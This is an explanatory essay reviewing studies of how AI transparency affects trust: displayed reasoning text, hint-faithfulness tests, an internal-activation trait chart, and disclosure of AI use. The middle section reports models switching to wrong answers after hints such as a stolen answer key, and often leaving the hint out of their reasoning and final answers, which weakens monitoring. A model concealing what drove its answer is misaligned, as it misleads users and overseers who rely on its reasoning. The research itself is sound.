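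Seeing an AI's written reasoning can make people follow it more, even when they have a good reason not to. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. Participants first studied ten past decisions. Then, for each of 40 candidates, they predicted whether the person should be hired, saw a recommendation from a Gemini model, and made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents per correct decision. Before the recommendation, some saw only the words "AI is thinking", while others saw a short or a long passage of reasoning.

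For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more towards the right answer than either of the other two. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| What participants saw | Agreement when both had the same facts | Agreement when the AI lacked a fact |
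|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Short reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% |

All three groups relied on the AI less when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning cut back less. The length of the reasoning made no difference. Having the third fact improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw the short version and 15.0 among those who saw the long one.

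Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The agreement figures support this, but the accuracy figures make the effect look somewhat larger than it was. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which partly explains why they improved less. The task was also artificial, since a formula determined who should be hired. A real manager might be more confident in their own impression of a candidate.

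Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished secondary school, most of whom could follow some of the science but could not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each group had 25 people.

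| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This does not support the summary's claim that reasoning text made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest among people who saw no explanation.

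Showing people arguments for and against the answer seems to have worked best, because it reduced acceptance of wrong answers and increased acceptance of right ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. By a rough calculation, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and none of the differences in the last column is that large. The safest conclusion is that reasoning text did not protect people from wrong answers, since they still accepted more than half of them.

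Participants were also poor judges of which text told them how the AI had worked. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning text. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, without access to how the first model had reached its answer. The reasoning text may have been rated lower because it was hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as harder to interpret and more mentally demanding than a summary or an explanation of it.

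Text unrelated to how a chatbot produces its reply can still make a good impression. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to describe a bad habit and an upsetting situation to a chatbot. Some saw a "thinking" message for five seconds before the advice appeared. One version promised evidence-based expert guidance, and another promised empathy. The researchers generated these messages separately from the advice, which they produced with the same instructions in every group.

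People who saw the promise of expertise gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 among people who saw no message. Those who saw the promise of empathy gave it 65.4, which was not significantly higher than the score with no message. Only one of the four statements used for this score mentioned trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The pause may have helped too, since some participants liked that the chatbot seemed to be taking its time. The messages did not significantly increase people's desire to talk to it again.

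Other features of an answer may be more useful than its reasoning. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Visible contradictions and links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources give people something to check, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) mentions research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

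### Whether the text mentions what influenced the answer

Reasoning text can mislead people even when every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out what changed the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested for this in 2025 by putting hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the text mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

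Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was right, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning text mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

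How often the text mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. The text mentioned the stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases and the professor in 53.9 percent. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the text mentioned it in only 35.5 percent. A reader would therefore have been least likely to learn about the influence of a previous answer, and long conversations ordinarily contain previous answers.

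The rates depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 percent, while Anthropic's researchers had found 39 percent. Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for counting a mention, and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same responses raised Young's overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, so the numbers may not hold for today's best systems. Still, in both studies the models often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers.

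People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword analysis, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but at least part of it may arise because final answers are much shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a summary that dropped the hint from the reasoning text would hide it from users.

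Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can still help people monitor a model without being a complete record of its computation. A mention of a stolen answer key is a useful warning, but finding nothing suspicious in the text is much weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

Readers are unlikely to notice the omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a picture and a short description, along with the AI's reasoning. The researchers had altered some of the reasoning by adding a contradiction, inventing a detail or removing an important step. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69 percent of people noticed the contradiction and 66 percent the invented detail, but only 39 percent noticed the missing step. Even when the reasoning was sound, 16 percent reported an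 error. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered AI reasoning that the researchers examined.

Trust fell when the AI's reasoning was faulty, from 3.23 on a seven-point scale to 2.86 for missing steps, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for invented details. Trust correlated much more strongly with whether people agreed with the AI's verdict (0.82). Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying it raises trust. It may also overstate how often people notice errors in everyday use, when nobody asks them to look.

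### A display of activity inside the model

Measurements taken inside a model avoid one problem with reasoning text because they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) turned such measurements into a chart for people designing chatbots. A designer writes instructions such as "be warm and supportive", and the chart predicts how empathetic, flattering or toxic the chatbot will be.

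To build the measure for empathy, the researchers had a small language model respond to the same situations under instructions to be empathetic and instructions to be cold. They averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each set of responses. Subtracting the cold average from the empathetic one gave a direction, *b*, that represents empathy. If *a* is the activity at the end of a designer's instructions, the empathy score is

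(*a* · *b*) ÷ ‖*b*‖

The score is how far *a* extends in the direction of *b*. A positive score predicts an empathetic chatbot and a negative score predicts a cold one. The researchers tested the scores on instructions that specified different amounts of each trait. The amount specified explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 percent for making things up.

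Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for ten minutes. Afterwards, the 42 who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others. This difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.042), and the other nine comparisons of the two groups' questionnaire answers found no significant difference. The chart group had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and its trust did not grow significantly more than the other group's. The study is therefore weak evidence that the chart raised trust.

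The study found that the chart raised trust, but it did not test whether the chart helped people predict the chatbot's behaviour. Participants predicted their chatbot's traits before anyone saw the chart, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more honesty and less flattery than the scores indicated. The researchers never asked for new predictions afterwards. They asked only how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers also judged predictions against the scores, not against what the chatbot went on to say.

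The chart did not noticeably change what people did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their instructions on average and ended up with similar chatbots. Yet those who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. One of them had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the chart that these traits scored low, and then received false information from the chatbot. The low scores were a correct warning in that case, and a study with a harder design task might find more like it.

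### Disclosing that somebody used AI

People often also use "transparency" to mean disclosing that somebody used AI, which, unlike reasoning text and internal measurements, gives no information about how the system works. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on this kind of disclosure. People consistently placed less trust in professors, analysts and others who disclosed that they had used AI for their work than in those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a belief that using AI makes the work less legitimate.

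Participants were judging the person who had used AI, not the AI system, and they learned nothing about how the system worked, so the finding doesn't show that transparency damages trust in AI. A professor who marked essays with a short, readable scoring rule would have had to make the same disclosure as one who used a chatbot, and students might have objected just as much. To find out whether opacity contributed to the loss of trust, researchers would have to compare people who disclose using a black box with people who disclose using a system that anyone can inspect.
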